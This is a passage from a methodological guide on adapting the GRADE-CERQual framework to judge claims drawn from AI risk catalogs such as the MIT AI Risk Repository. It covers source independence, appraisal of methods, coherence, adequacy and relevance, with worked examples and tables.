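Here c is the number of catalogs, r is the number of distinct sources, and N is the total number of citations, counting a source once for each catalog that cites it. The numerator is the number of repeat citations, meaning those after the first for each source. The denominator is the number of repeats there would be if every catalog cited every source. The result is 0% if no two catalogs share a source and 100% if they all cite exactly the same ones.

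Suppose four catalogs cite ten sources between them. Two sources appear in all four catalogs, two appear in three, two appear in two, and the other four appear in one each. That makes 22 citations, so the overlap is (22 − 10) / (40 − 10), or 40%.

The overlap depends on what counts as a distinct source. Suppose three of the four sources that appeared only once were the Weidinger papers, each cited by a different catalog. Merging them into one source shared by three catalogs leaves eight sources and still 22 citations, which raises the overlap to (22 − 8) / (32 − 8), or 58%. An assessor should therefore merge document families before calculating the overlap.

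The corrected covered area shows how often catalogs share sources, but not how much the sources are worth together. Two teams that have never read each other's work can still make the same mistake if both relied on the same news coverage. The effective number of sources allows for this. Suppose n sources each estimate the same quantity with errors of similar size, and the correlation between any two of their errors is p. Averaging correlated estimates removes less error than averaging independent ones. If each estimate has variance v, the variance of the average is (v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)p). An average of m independent estimates would have variance v/m. Setting the two equal gives:

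Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)p)

With ten sources and a correlation of 0.5, this is 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8. The table gives the results for other values, including the 74 frameworks in the 2026 version of the repository.

| Correlation between errors | Effective number, 10 sources | Effective number, 74 sources | Maximum for any number of sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 74 | None |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 8.9 | 10 |
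| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

At a correlation of 0.5 between frameworks, going from ten to 74 adds almost no evidence. An unlimited number would be worth no more than two independent sources. One study with independent evidence would strengthen a claim more than dozens of further frameworks.

These figures are illustrative. No one appears to have measured the correlation between AI risk frameworks, and it surely isn't the same for every pair. The formula also assumes numerical estimates, while most frameworks only assert that a risk exists. An assessor can still try a low and a high correlation to see whether the conclusion holds for both. Using the corrected covered area as the correlation would be wrong, because catalogs can share 40% of their possible citations without their sources' errors having a correlation of 0.4.

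### When repetition counts as evidence

This merging could discard useful information. A security researcher who cites an earlier paper on data leaks may have seen many leaks herself and cited the paper only out of courtesy. Greenberg accepts that many beliefs that spread through repetition rest on sound data. The frameworks in the repository also differ widely in what they cover, so their authors evidently aren't just copying one another's lists.

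The objection applies to only some documents, and an assessor can often tell which. The best sign that a document reflects separate judgment is that it draws on separate evidence. Two of the frameworks that the MIT AI Risk Initiative added in December 2025 base their categories on real events. Li and colleagues analyzed 499 publicly reported incidents involving generative AI, and Stanley and Lettie analyzed 135 involving chatbots. If either analysis found cases of the harm in question, those cases are support that earlier frameworks did not supply. Some incidents could be in both collections, so the assessor should compare the cases before counting the two frameworks as separate sources.

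Publication dates can rule out copying in one direction. Only five of the 65 documents in the 2025 version appeared before 2021, including a 2018 report by the insurer Allianz and a 2018 review of research on the safety of artificial general intelligence. Weidinger's papers can't be the source of a claim in either document, although Weidinger's team could have taken a claim from them.

Copying tends to leave traces, such as the same unusual example, a distinctive phrase or a shared mistake. If another catalog repeated the MIT list's mistake of crediting a framework to "Sherma", for instance, its compilers very likely took the reference from that list. But authors who cite a framework and then dispute part of it have clearly done some thinking of their own, so the claims they keep deserve more weight.

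The simplest way to trace a risk's source is to ask the people who listed it. When Slattery and colleagues add a document, they already email its authors to request suggestions for others. They could also ask what led the authors to include their main risks, and whether they had any evidence beyond the works they cited. Some authors won't remember and others may overstate their independence, but even partial answers would be more than anyone has now.

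If the origin of a claim remains unclear, the assessor should report a range for the number of independent sources. The assessor gets the low figure by merging every document that might depend on another, and the high figure by merging only the known families. For the editor's entry, the range might be three to seven. If the confidence rating would be the same at either figure, the assessor can stop tracing.

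## Judging the methods behind the sources and the catalog

Once the editor knows how many separate sources support her claim, she has to ask what methods each one used to reach it, since independent sources can still be badly done. GRADE-CERQual calls this component methodological limitations. She should also ask how the compilers built the catalog, since they may have missed documents or recorded them wrongly. She needs to judge the sources and the catalog separately because a carefully compiled catalog can list careless papers.

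### Which flaws matter for a finding

Under GRADE-CERQual, reviewers first appraise each source, then ask whether the flaws across all the sources behind a finding could have changed that finding. *How to assess methodological limitations* (Munthe-Kaas, Bohren and colleagues, 2018), part of the GRADE-CERQual guidance, illustrates this with two findings from a review of how medical staff treat women during childbirth. In many of the studies, the researchers who collected the data also worked as maternity caregivers. The first finding, that women preferred female practitioners, rested on nine such studies. The reviewers had little or no concern, because they didn't think this dual role affected what women said about their preference. The second finding, based on 20 studies, was that some women complained of rough treatment during intimate examinations. The reviewers had moderate concerns about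 this finding, because women might hold back criticism of caregivers when talking to one.

Reviewers start by assuming there are no concerns about the methods and then choose one of four levels. "No or very minor" and "minor" concerns don't change the confidence rating, "moderate" concerns may lower it, and "serious" concerns do lower it. A source's serious flaws matter more if it supplies most of the data. If a paper leaves out something important about its method, Munthe-Kaas and colleagues suggest writing to its authors. They also warn against using reporting checklists to measure quality, since a paper can describe a poor method thoroughly.

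### Adapting CAMELOT to AI risk documents

Reviewers have more than 100 appraisal tools to choose from. Munthe-Kaas, Glenton and colleagues (2019), in *Systematic mapping of existing tools to appraise methodological strengths and limitations*, found it unclear which was most appropriate. Some of the same researchers then built CAMELOT, a new tool for use with GRADE-CERQual, described in *Developing CAMELOT for assessing methodological limitations of qualitative research* (Munthe-Kaas, Booth and colleagues, 2024).

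CAMELOT has 12 domains. Four cover the background to a study: its aim, researchers, stakeholders (including funders) and context. The other eight cover its design and conduct: research strategy, theory, ethics, equity and inclusion, recruitment, data collection, analysis, and presentation of findings. The reviewer judges how well the design and conduct fit the background, then assigns the study a level of concern without adding up scores. The reviewer then combines the assessments of the studies behind each finding. In one example, four studies supported a finding that adults doubt any link between parents' diet and their children's mental health. One study raised no or minimal concerns, one minor, one moderate and one serious. The concerns about the last were serious because a soda and snack company had funded it and the research was not independent. Overall, the finding received "moderate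 concerns".

CAMELOT is still new, and Munthe-Kaas and colleagues, who interviewed only six users, acknowledge that it has not been widely piloted or validated. An early version required 72 separate judgments of fit, and the developers reduced that number after one tester tried to apply it. According to JBI's *Assessing methodological quality of qualitative studies*, researchers still disagree about which criteria to use and whether to exclude studies that do badly on them.

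CAMELOT assumes that researchers gathered data from participants. Among the common kinds of AI risk document, only a report of an expert workshop comes close to that. CAMELOT allows for some domains not being relevant to every study, so an assessor can drop those and reword the rest. The version below is an untested adaptation.

| Domain | Conceptual paper | Literature survey | Expert workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
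| Aim | Does the author argue that the harm is real, or only define a category for it? | Did the authors look for evidence of harm, or for categories? | Did the organizers ask whether the harm is real, or ask for a list of possible harms? |
| Researchers and stakeholders | Do the author or funders sell these systems or campaign against them? | Do the authors rely heavily on their own earlier work? | Who paid for the workshop, and who chose the experts? |
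| Selection | Does the author discuss cases where the harm didn't follow? | Where did the authors search, and what did they exclude? | Which experts declined, and which fields had nobody present? |
| Data collection | Which premises rest on observation, and which on assumption? | Did a second person check what the authors took from each paper? | Did participants give their views privately before the discussion? |
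| Analysis | Does the conclusion follow, and does the author answer objections? | What did the authors do with conflicting results? | How did the organizers turn the discussion into a list, and did they record dissent? |

JBI's six questions about expert opinion examine a conceptual paper's logic in more detail. A shorter general checklist appears in *Recruiters' perspectives of recruiting women during pregnancy and childbirth to clinical trials*. The checklist's questions include whether the evidence is sufficient for the claims and whether the researchers considered their own influence on the results. Whichever tool an assessor uses, it is best to leave out questions about the amount of data or how well the setting matches, because GRADE-CERQual covers those under adequacy and relevance.

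### The methods of the repository's sources

Slattery and colleagues published counts of document types and methods for the 65 documents in the March 2025 version of the MIT repository. The main text of their 2026 article updates only some of these counts.

| | March 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| All documents | 65 | 74 |
| Journal articles | 25 | 25 |
| Preprints | 22 | 26 |
| Conference papers | 6 | 8 |
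| Reports | 12 | 15 |
| Type of AI left undefined | 26 | 27 |
| Narrative review or survey | 20 | No update |
| Systematic review | 7 | No update |
| Expert consultation | 7 | No update |
| No method described in any detail | 25 | No update |
| Explicit definition of risk | 8 | No update |

The 25 documents with no detailed description of a method make up 38% of the 2025 version. The omission isn't always a fault. A conceptual paper may involve no method beyond thinking and writing, and readers can judge its argument from the page. The omission matters more in a survey of the literature, because readers can't tell what its authors searched for or left out. If they collected only papers that warn of a harm, the survey will make the harm look better supported than it is.

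When authors don't define risk, they can also list causes, such as poor training data, alongside the harms that might result. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their database doesn't separate the two. Six of the eight documents that define risk describe it as some combination of probability and severity. Slattery and colleagues use a looser definition, "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence" connected with developing or deploying AI, which almost any imaginable harm would meet.

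### How the compilers built the catalog

Slattery and colleagues registered their plan in April 2024 and searched Scopus, an index of academic research, and seven preprint servers on 4 April. They disclose that they later added two exclusion rules. The search, citations and experts' suggestions produced 17,288 records. The team screened 7,945 of these by title and abstract, read 91 documents in full, and included 43. Of those, 21 came from the search, 13 from citations and 9 from suggestions.

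Nobody looked at the other 9,343 records. The team used ASReview, a program that learns from screeners' decisions and ranks the remaining records by likely relevance, so that people can stop before the end of the list. One author screened everything from citations and suggestions, so the unread records must all have come from the database search, which returned 13,171 records. People therefore looked at less than a third of the search results.

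Slattery and colleagues planned to stop screening when four conditions held: they had screened more than 10% of the records, they had screened at least twice as many as they expected to be relevant, the last 50 had contained nothing relevant, and four key papers chosen in advance had all turned up. The first three conditions held, but one key paper was still several thousand places down the model's list, which they blame on a bug in the model. They switched to a different model, which placed the paper among its first two records. They continued until another 50 records contained nothing relevant, and then rechecked some of the records they had rejected.

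The safeguard worked only because the team already knew which paper to look for. Three of the four conditions had been met while a relevant paper was still thousands of places away, and the safeguard would not have caught a paper that nobody on the team knew about. The second model makes missing such a paper less likely. The stopping rule is meant to find 95% of relevant records, but Slattery and colleagues don't report testing whether it did.

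The repository now depends much more on recommendations. All 31 documents added after the first 43 were suggested by authors, other experts or users of the website. In the 2026 version, 40 of the 74 documents (54%) came from recommendations and only 21 (28%) from the database search. Neither paper describes repeating that search. People tend to recommend work they already know, so the catalog may favor well-connected authors. The compilers do screen suggestions, however. They included 22 of the 44 documents suggested up to March 2025, but only 9 of the next 78.

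The number of people who checked each decision also varied:

| Step | Who did it | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Screening titles and abstracts | Two people, independently | A trial on 23 records, with agreement on 21 |
| Reading full documents | One person | A second person read 10%, with complete agreement |
| Copying out risks | One person per document | A pilot-tested template, practice rounds and regular meetings |
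| Sorting risks into categories | One person per risk | Written definitions and team discussion where needed |
| Rating the quality of sources | Nobody | None |

The complete agreement on full documents offers limited reassurance because it covers only about nine documents (10% of 91). Two people who disagreed on one document in four would still agree on nine in a row about 7% of the time.

Slattery and colleagues wanted an overview they could produce quickly and others could reproduce, and in 2025 they called their study a "rapid systematic review". To avoid imposing their own interpretations, they copied risks in the original authors' words and sorted them by those words. They point out that this can lead them to attribute a risk to AI when the original authors hold developers responsible, because authors often write phrases like "the model generates" when describing biased systems. In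 2026 they added that having two people copy and sort each risk would reduce errors, and that they hadn't formally tested whether outsiders would sort risks the same way.

The March 2025 paper contains some errors. Its summary lists Gabriel and colleagues as having the widest coverage, with 19 of the 24 subdomains, but the paper's own table shows 16 for them and 19 for Gipiškis and colleagues. The totals in that table omit multi-agent risks, so a paper devoted entirely to that subject scores zero. The paper also appears to have swapped two documents. The table of domains shows a paper by Ferrara covering all seven domains and a document from TC260, a Chinese standards committee, covering two, while the table of subdomains shows the reverse. These errors don't affect the main results much, but they could mislead someone who uses the tables to find the sources for a particular risk.

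Not rating sources is defensible in a catalog meant to show how authors classify risks, since excluding weak papers could hide unusual ideas. But compilers can rate sources without excluding any. In *Well-being of health workers providing maternal and newborn care*, a 2026 review, two people independently applied CAMELOT to the sampled papers, excluded none on that basis, and used the results when rating each finding. A column of similar ratings in the repository would save later assessors from starting again.

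### Peer review as a shortcut

An assessor who trusted only the journal articles would discount much of the most influential work in this field. Ten of the 20 most-cited documents in the March 2025 version were preprints, including the most cited, a 2021 paper by Weidinger's team with 1,106 citations. Keeping only journal articles and conference papers would leave 33 of the 74 documents in the 2026 version. This would exclude the newest material most heavily, because the number of journal articles stayed at 25 while the collection grew by nine documents.

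An assessor also can't rely on peer review to confirm the risks in a catalog. A reviewer can reasonably approve a classification of risks because its categories are clear and useful, without checking whether each harm occurs. Journals can also spread unsupported claims, as the β amyloid papers that Greenberg traced show.

Comparing the repository's preprint with its journal article offers a small test of peer review. The journal article is more explicit about the lack of duplicate checking and outside validation, though reviewers may not have been the reason. It also drops the word "rapid" and calls the study a "systematic review", although the search and screening are the same. It says that most of the documents appeared as preprints or conference papers, but by its own count only 34 of 74 did. It gives the share of risks attributed to people as 38% in one place and 37% in another. Peer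 review may have improved the paper, but it didn't catch these inconsistencies.

Even the label "journal article" can be wrong. The 2025 paper applies it to Yampolskiy's 2016 taxonomy, but the 2026 article's reference list places that taxonomy in a conference's workshop proceedings. Publication status is worth recording, and an assessor short of time could reasonably read unreviewed documents more closely, but that status shouldn't decide the level of concern.

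### Rating the editor's claim

According to the editor's entry, personalized AI-generated misinformation creates filter bubbles. The March 2025 table lists ten documents under that subdomain. Eight are papers led by Hogenhout, Clarke, Hendrycks, Maas, Weidinger, Gabriel, Abercrombie and Uuk, and one is a report from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group. The tenth is the TC260 document or, if the table swaps the two names, Ferrara's paper, so the editor should open both. No two of the ten belong to the same known family of related documents.

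She first notes that all ten documents mainly aim to classify risks, which is a poor fit for a claim about effects on users. Weidinger and Gabriel led their papers at Google DeepMind, which develops AI, while the advocacy group campaigns on privacy. Because these interests could bias the documents in different directions, she has only minor concerns about who wrote them.

She then reads each passage for evidence about users. If a document reports or cites a study of what people saw, she appraises that study directly, and it may deserve a much better rating than the framework where she found it. If she finds none, she records: "Serious concerns. The sources classify risks and offer no observations of users." If she already started the confidence rating at low for this reason, she doesn't lower it further.

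The same ten documents would get different ratings if she were assessing other claims:

| Finding | Flaws that matter | Level of concern |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized AI misinformation creates filter bubbles | The sources offer no observations of users | Serious, unless she finds user studies |
| Some authors treat the loss of a shared reality as a separate risk | Possible sorting errors, which she can check by reading the ten documents | No or very minor |
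| Only 16% of AI risk frameworks mention this risk | Unread search results, reliance on recommendations, and one person sorting each risk | Moderate |

Of the three findings, only the last depends heavily on how the compilers worked. Reading the ten documents wouldn't show whether it is correct, because the compilers could have missed other frameworks or sorted them under another heading.

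## Checking whether the sources agree and whether they say enough

The ten documents behind the editor's entry could all be careful work and still describe slightly different harms, a problem GRADE-CERQual covers under coherence. They could also agree completely but give the subject only one sentence each, which it covers under adequacy.

### Looking for sources that don't fit

An assessor checks coherence by looking for three problems that Lewin and colleagues describe: material that contradicts the finding, material too vague or incomplete to show whether it supports the finding, and a plausible alternative explanation that nobody has examined.

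The examples come from a review of women who managed a medical abortion at home. The finding that women "are comfortable with the process" raised moderate concerns, because the women's experiences varied more than that. There were only minor concerns about a fuller version of the finding, in which some women felt overwhelmed, some felt comfortable and empowered, and some found the process much like any other minor procedure.

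Findings that explain something are harder to get right. One finding listed the conditions for a good experience, including a sense of control, access to information and trust in trained providers. It raised serious concerns because women in one study met the conditions and still had a bad experience, and other studies defined the conditions too loosely to check. Another finding, which held up much better, was that women had bad experiences despite counselling from trained providers because events hadn't matched what the providers had told them to expect. The reviewers looked for other explanations, such as poor counselling, and found no data to support them.

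Rewording a finding can improve its coherence but also make it useless. For example, "AI may affect the information people see" fits every source in the MIT repository but is too vague to help anyone. Lewin and colleagues warn against this kind of rewording. They would rather report a useful finding and note serious concerns about it, particularly if it draws attention to something important and poorly understood.

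A catalog makes contradictions hard to find. Lewin and colleagues assume that reviewers copied out everything relevant to a finding, including any data that didn't fit it. Slattery's team copied out only categories of risk and their descriptions, so the database leaves out doubts that an author expresses elsewhere in the document. The assessor therefore has to check each document for qualifications, then search outside the catalog for studies that looked for the harm and didn't find it.

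At least two explanations rival the editor's claim that personalized AI misinformation creates filter bubbles. People may choose news they already agree with, or ordinary recommendation algorithms may choose it for them. Either could produce a filter bubble without any AI-generated misinformation. If none of her ten authors discusses these possibilities, she has a coherence problem even though all ten agree.

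### Using the causal codes to find disagreement

An assessor can start with the repository's Causal Taxonomy, because Slattery and colleagues published the codes for cause and intent in each subdomain. The table shows the most common code in the March 2025 version, along with the share of documents and entries. It uses "Unclear" for the code the compilers call "Other".

| Subdomain | Documents | Entries | Most common cause | Most common intent |
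|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | 6% | AI, 70% | Unintentional, 80% |
| Toxic content | 33% | 8% | AI, 82% | Unclear, 64% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 1% | AI, 56% | Unintentional, 88% |
| Loss of privacy | 59% | 5% | AI, 58% | Unintentional, 53% |
| Security vulnerabilities and attacks | 37% | 7% | People, 77% | Intentional, 73% |
| False or misleading information | 37% | 3% | AI, 90% | Unintentional, 71% |
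| Pollution of information ecosystem | 16% | 1% | AI, 44% | Unclear, 50% |
| Disinformation and surveillance | 51% | 6% | People, 70% | Intentional, 90% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 57% | 5% | People, 76% | Intentional, 85% |
| Fraud, scams and manipulation | 40% | 5% | People, 79% | Intentional, 81% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 32% | 4% | People, 45% | Unintentional, 61% |
| Loss of human agency | 33% | 3% | Unclear, 45% | Unclear, 45% |
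| Power centralization | 41% | 4% | People, 72% | Intentional, 38% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 41% | 3% | People, 52% | Unclear, 48% |
| Devaluation of human effort | 35% | 2% | People, 50% | Unclear, 43% |
| Competitive dynamics | 21% | 1% | People, 68% | Intentional and unintentional, 42% each |
| Governance failure | 30% | 4% | People, 57% | Unintentional, 54% |
| Environmental harm | 38% | 4% | AI, 48% | Unintentional, 69% |
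| AI pursuing its own goals | 48% | 7% | AI, 72% | Intentional, 50% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 25% | 4% | AI, 91% | Intentional, 69% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 56% | 9% | AI, 66% | Unintentional, 70% |
| Lack of transparency | 33% | 3% | AI, 53% | Unintentional, 55% |
| AI welfare and rights | 3% | Under 1% | People, 67% | Unclear, 67% |
| Multi-agent risks | 5% | 3% | AI, 70% | Unintentional, 46% |

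The sources seem to agree that fraud is mainly caused by people. The compilers coded people as the cause in 79% of entries and AI systems in 6%, and did not clearly assign the other 15% to either. The sources also seem to agree on who is responsible for power centralization, but not on whether it is intentional. The compilers coded 38% of its entries as intentional, 28% as unintentional and 34% as unclear, which works out to about 18, 13 and 16 of 47 entries.

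Such a split can mean that the authors disagree, that they were vague, or that the label covers several risks. Slattery and colleagues suggest that a mixed subdomain is either more contested or more complex than others, and they add that authors often leave intent out. The percentages can't separate these possibilities, but the entries usually can. An assessor can put them side by side, with the name of the source next to each, and ask:

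- Are the authors describing the same event? If so, and they give incompatible accounts of it, they disagree, and this counts against any finding that takes a side.
- Did the author say anything about intent? If not, the entry supports neither side. The full document may settle the matter.
- Does one document have entries on both sides? Its authors probably aren't contradicting themselves. They are more likely to be listing two risks.

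The label "power centralization" probably explains part of the split. Its definition covers both the concentration of power and the unfair distribution of benefits. It would include a government that uses AI to increase its control over a country, and also a market where most of the profit goes to whoever owns the largest systems. The government acts on purpose, but the market could develop without anyone planning it. An assessor who finds both should rate them as separate findings.

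The codes are another source of confusion. "Intentional" means the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal, not that anyone wanted to do harm. A company's dominance of its industry would count as intentional if the company expected it and carried on. Authors seldom state what a company expected, so a coder has to infer it or choose "unclear". The compilers use "unclear" both when an author doesn't mention intent and when the harm could arise deliberately or by accident, as they did for an entry about AI systems infringing privacy through the data they collect.

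The word "privacy" can also cover several different risks. Slattery and colleagues point out that some authors use it for a model leaking sensitive training data and others for freedom from government surveillance. Even within the privacy subdomain, their summary includes both models that accidentally reproduce people's medical records and attackers who extract private information. The finding "AI threatens privacy" would look well supported because authors with quite different worries could all agree with it.

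How much a disagreement between sources matters depends on the finding. Disagreement about intent is a serious problem for the finding "companies are deliberately using AI to concentrate power". It hardly affects "AI is concentrating power in a few companies", which could be true whether or not companies intend it. *Perception and lived experience of movement in patients with fibromyalgia*, a review of patients with a chronic pain condition, likewise considered whether any variation could plausibly be explained before rating coherence.

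### Agreement that comes from the coding

Slattery and colleagues read these percentages as a sign of how consistently authors discuss a risk, but some of the consistency comes from how the team sorted the entries. Their definition of the fraud subdomain begins with "Using AI systems to gain a personal advantage over others", which implies that a person is using the system. If a chatbot accidentally gave a customer a wrong answer that cost them money, a coder would put the entry under false information instead. It is therefore unsurprising that the coders named people as the cause of most fraud entries. The 21% where they didn't are more interesting, and an assessor should read those first.

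The same applies elsewhere in the table. The definition of false information includes the word "inadvertently", and 71% of the entries in that subdomain are unintentional. The three subdomains with the highest shares of intentional risks are all in the domain "Malicious actors and misuse".

Coding also removes detail. Suppose one author thinks AI increases fraud by making convincing emails easy to write, while another thinks emails make no difference and the danger is cloned voices. Both entries would be coded "human", "intentional" and "post-deployment", so the two authors would appear to agree completely. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that starting from an existing framework imposes a "lens" that may not match the original authors' views. Coding a source's exact wording helps, but even a coder who does this perfectly still has to choose one of three options.

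The clearest case is the subdomain for multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with one another. According to *MIT living AI Risk Repository*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, this was the subdomain the compilers added when they expanded the repository to 65 documents. One of the new documents was *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025), a long report on this subject.

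Hammond et al. divide the subject into three kinds of failure (miscoordination, conflict and collusion) and seven risk factors. The repository's definition of the subdomain mentions conflict, collusion, selection pressures, security vulnerabilities, and a lack of shared information and trust, nearly all of which appear in Hammond et al.'s scheme. The compilers seem to have built the subdomain around this report, so the close fit is no evidence that anyone else sees the subject the same way.

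### How much material a finding needs

A finding can fit its sources perfectly and still be based on too little data. Adequacy depends on richness, meaning whether the sources give enough detail to understand the subject, and on quantity. Lewin and colleagues set no minimum for either, because the amount needed depends on the claim. One in-depth interview can show that an experience is possible, and three can show that people experience the same thing very differently, but it takes more interviews to show that an experience is common.

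Their examples, from three health reviews, make the point better than a threshold would.

| Finding | Material behind it | Concerns about adequacy |
|---|---|---|
| Parents generally found that they received too little information about vaccination | 17 studies, often thin | None or very minor |
| People liked lay health workers because the workers were kind, respectful and similar to themselves | 25 studies, nine of them detailed about the reasons | Minor |
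| Parents want vaccination information in more places, such as schools and libraries | 4 studies, thin | Moderate |
| People living near town preferred doctors to lay health workers | 2 studies, thin | Serious |
| Health facilities in Benin and Sierra Leone may detain mothers or babies until someone pays the bill | 2 studies, thin | Serious |

The first finding did better than the second, despite having fewer and thinner studies, because it only describes what parents thought, while the second also explains why people held an opinion. The finding about detention had two studies, which would normally be more acceptable for such a narrow finding. The reviewers wanted more evidence because the finding was unexpected and the studies didn't show how often facilities did this or for how long.

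Most of these distinctions carry over to AI risks. A rich passage names the kind of system and the people harmed, describes each step between them, and gives a case or an experiment, while a thin one gives only a label and a sentence. To test a passage, the assessor can write out the steps from the AI system to the harm using only what the author provides. If the assessor has to supply a step, the passage is too thin to support an explanation, though it may still show that the author considers this a risk.

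Adequacy differs from saturation, a term qualitative researchers often use for the point when new material stops producing new themes. A catalog can reach saturation even if there is little support for each risk. The nine frameworks that the compilers added in December 2025 brought no new subdomain, which suggests that the repository's list of subjects is fairly complete. Whether anyone has shown that a particular harm occurs is a separate question.

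### Why entry counts mislead

Multi-agent risks and false information each account for 3% of entries, but false information appears in far more documents. Of the 63 documents with codable risks in the March 2025 version, 23 include false information and three include multi-agent risks. The number of entries in the table below is an estimate calculated from the causal percentages.

| Subdomain | Documents | Approximate entries with causal codes | Entries per document |
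|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 40 | 74 | 1.9 |
| False or misleading information | 23 | 41 | 1.8 |
| Multi-agent risks | 3 | 46 | 15 |
| AI welfare and rights | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |

The three documents that cover multi-agent risks are Hammond et al.'s report, Uuk's taxonomy of systemic risks, and Gipiškis's report on risk sources. Uuk's taxonomy covers 17 subdomains and Gipiškis's report covers 19, so each is unlikely to devote many entries to multi-agent risks. Hammond et al.'s report covers only multi-agent risks. Its three failure modes and seven risk factors could supply ten entries, before counting the instances it describes under each. The report probably accounts for most of the 46 entries.

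The published tables don't break the entries down by document, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative lets anyone copy the full database as a spreadsheet. An assessor can filter it for "Multi-agent risks" and count the rows for each paper to see how many come from Hammond et al. alone. This takes a few minutes and is worth doing before quoting any subdomain's share of entries.

Suppose Hammond et al. supply 36 of the 46 entries on multi-agent risks and the other two documents supply ten. If Hammond et al. had presented the same experiments and examples under three headings instead of 36, the total would be 13, and the subdomain's share of the repository would fall from 3% to under 1%. If they had split each of the 36 headings in two without adding any evidence, the total would be 82, and multi-agent risks would overtake cyberattacks and weapons.

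The percentages for causal codes have the same weakness because they are also shares of entries. The repository attributes 70% of multi-agent risks to AI systems, but that figure may largely reflect how one team writes rather than a consensus. Counting documents, after merging any that aren't independent, is a safer way to judge both coherence and adequacy.

Even document counts can overstate the support for a finding, because they apply to a whole subdomain. Forty documents mention unfair discrimination, but in their summary of that subdomain, Slattery and colleagues cite two for wrongful rejection of loan applications, three for discriminatory hiring, and two for police misidentifying and arresting people. Other documents may mention these harms too, so an assessor rating a finding about wrongful arrests should start from two documents, rather than 40, and look for more.

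### Few documents, one of them thorough

An assessor who has learned to distrust high entry counts can still easily make the mistake of dismissing a risk because few documents mention it. Multi-agent risks appear in only three of 63 documents, which would put them near the bottom of any ranking by document count. But Hammond et al. draw on real examples and experiments, which many longer lists of risks lack. In one case that Slattery and colleagues take from Hammond et al., driving models trained on American and Indian conventions for yielding to emergency vehicles blocked traffic in 77.5% of scenarios, even though they shared the goal of clearing a path.

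If the experiment was sound, that result is enough to support the claim that AI systems with a shared goal can get in each other's way, even if no other document in the repository mentions the subject. The claim that deployed AI agents often do so would need evidence from many systems in ordinary use. The two claims should therefore get different adequacy ratings, although their sources are the same.

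A low count can also mean that a catalog is missing recent work. The share of documents covering multi-agent risks rose from 5% to 7% in the 2026 version. One of the frameworks that the MIT AI Risk Initiative added between the two counts, by Anwar and colleagues, includes multi-agent safety failures. The Gradient Institute (2025) warned, in a report for organizations that run several AI agents together, that a group of individually safe agents may not be safe as a group. That report isn't among the repository's 74 frameworks. An assessor should read it and check whether its argument relies on Hammond et al. before counting it as an independent source.

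AI welfare is harder to rate. Only two documents mention it, a 2016 paper by Meek and colleagues and Uuk's taxonomy, and neither is mainly about it. The 2026 version added none. This is partly because the compilers exclude documents about a single category of risk, which would rule out a paper devoted to AI welfare. They evidently included Hammond et al. despite this rule, perhaps because they regarded its failure modes as separate categories. The rule still makes the repository a poor place to judge how much has been written about AI welfare, so an assessor would have to search elsewhere before giving a final rating.

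The subdomain has probably three entries, and each received a different combination of codes. In one, people cause the harm unintentionally. In another, people cause it but the intent is unclear, and in the third, an AI system causes it and the intent is again unclear. So few entries can't show that the literature is divided. Agreement between two sources is also weak evidence, because two sources leave little room for disagreement. The assessor should therefore write "too few sources to test" next to the coherence rating and record the weakness under adequacy.

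### Rules for rating the concerns

The four levels of concern work the same way here as they do for methodological limitations. The rules below adapt Lewin and colleagues' guidance to AI documents. Nobody has tested these rules, and the numbers in them are defaults open to dispute. The numbers refer to independent sources for the finding as worded, not to catalog entries.

| Concerns | Coherence | Adequacy |
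|---|---|---|
| None or very minor | All sources fit, or the finding explains those that don't. The assessor looked for rival explanations and found no support for them. | A simple claim has ten or more sources, even thin ones. Or the claim is only that something can happen, and one source documents a case in detail. |
| Minor | Sources differ on details that wouldn't change a decision, or define a term slightly differently. | An explanation has many sources, and several of them describe the steps in detail. |
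| Moderate | The finding omits variation that a reader would want to know about, or nobody has examined a plausible rival explanation. | A simple claim has about four thin sources, or an explanation relies on one detailed source. |
| Serious | Good evidence contradicts the part of the finding that people would act on, or most sources are too vague to show whether they support it. | An explanation, a broad claim or a surprising one has only a few thin sources. |

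Moderate concerns lower the confidence rating mainly when another component also has problems. If the sources disagree because one label covers two risks, the assessor should divide the finding and restart the assessment before giving any rating.

The editor's subdomain has about 18 entries with causal codes. The coders attributed eight to AI systems and five to people, and left five unclear. They marked only one as intentional. None of this contradicts her finding, which doesn't mention intent, but it suggests that her authors have different causes in mind. She records moderate concerns about coherence unless the sources deal with recommendation algorithms and people's own choice of news.

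Suppose that tracing leaves her with five independent sources, and she now has to judge their adequacy. Her finding is an explanation, so she looks for a source that describes how a person comes to see only personalized misinformation and what happens next. Her concerns are moderate if she finds one detailed account, and serious if all five sources contain only a sentence or two on the subject. If she has already recorded the lack of user studies under methodological limitations, she counts only thin reasoning here.

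## Checking whether the evidence fits present systems and places

The editor's ten documents could be sound, consistent and detailed and still not apply to her readers' situation. The most-cited document in the MIT repository dates from 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, so it couldn't have covered the products her readers use now. GRADE-CERQual covers this problem under relevance, which is how far the data behind a finding apply to the people, subject and setting the finding is about.

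### Indirect, partial and unclear relevance

In *How to assess relevance of the data* (2018), part of the GRADE-CERQual guidance, Noyes, Booth and colleagues tell reviewers to write down the context they care about before they look at the sources. For an AI risk, the context is the kind of system, the people affected, the place and the period. Reviewers then compare each source with that description and look for three kinds of mismatch.

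| Concern | What is wrong | Health example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | The source is about something similar | Studies of swine flu campaigns, for a finding about bird flu campaigns | Studies of social media feeds, for a finding about chatbots |
| Partial | The source covers only part of the context | Interviews with Jordanian Muslim women about divorce, for a finding about Muslim women in general | Experiments on American students, for a finding about all chatbot users |
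| Unclear | The source omits a detail that probably matters | A study of appointment reminders sent by phone that doesn't give the speakers' ages | A framework that warns about "AI" without naming a kind of AI |

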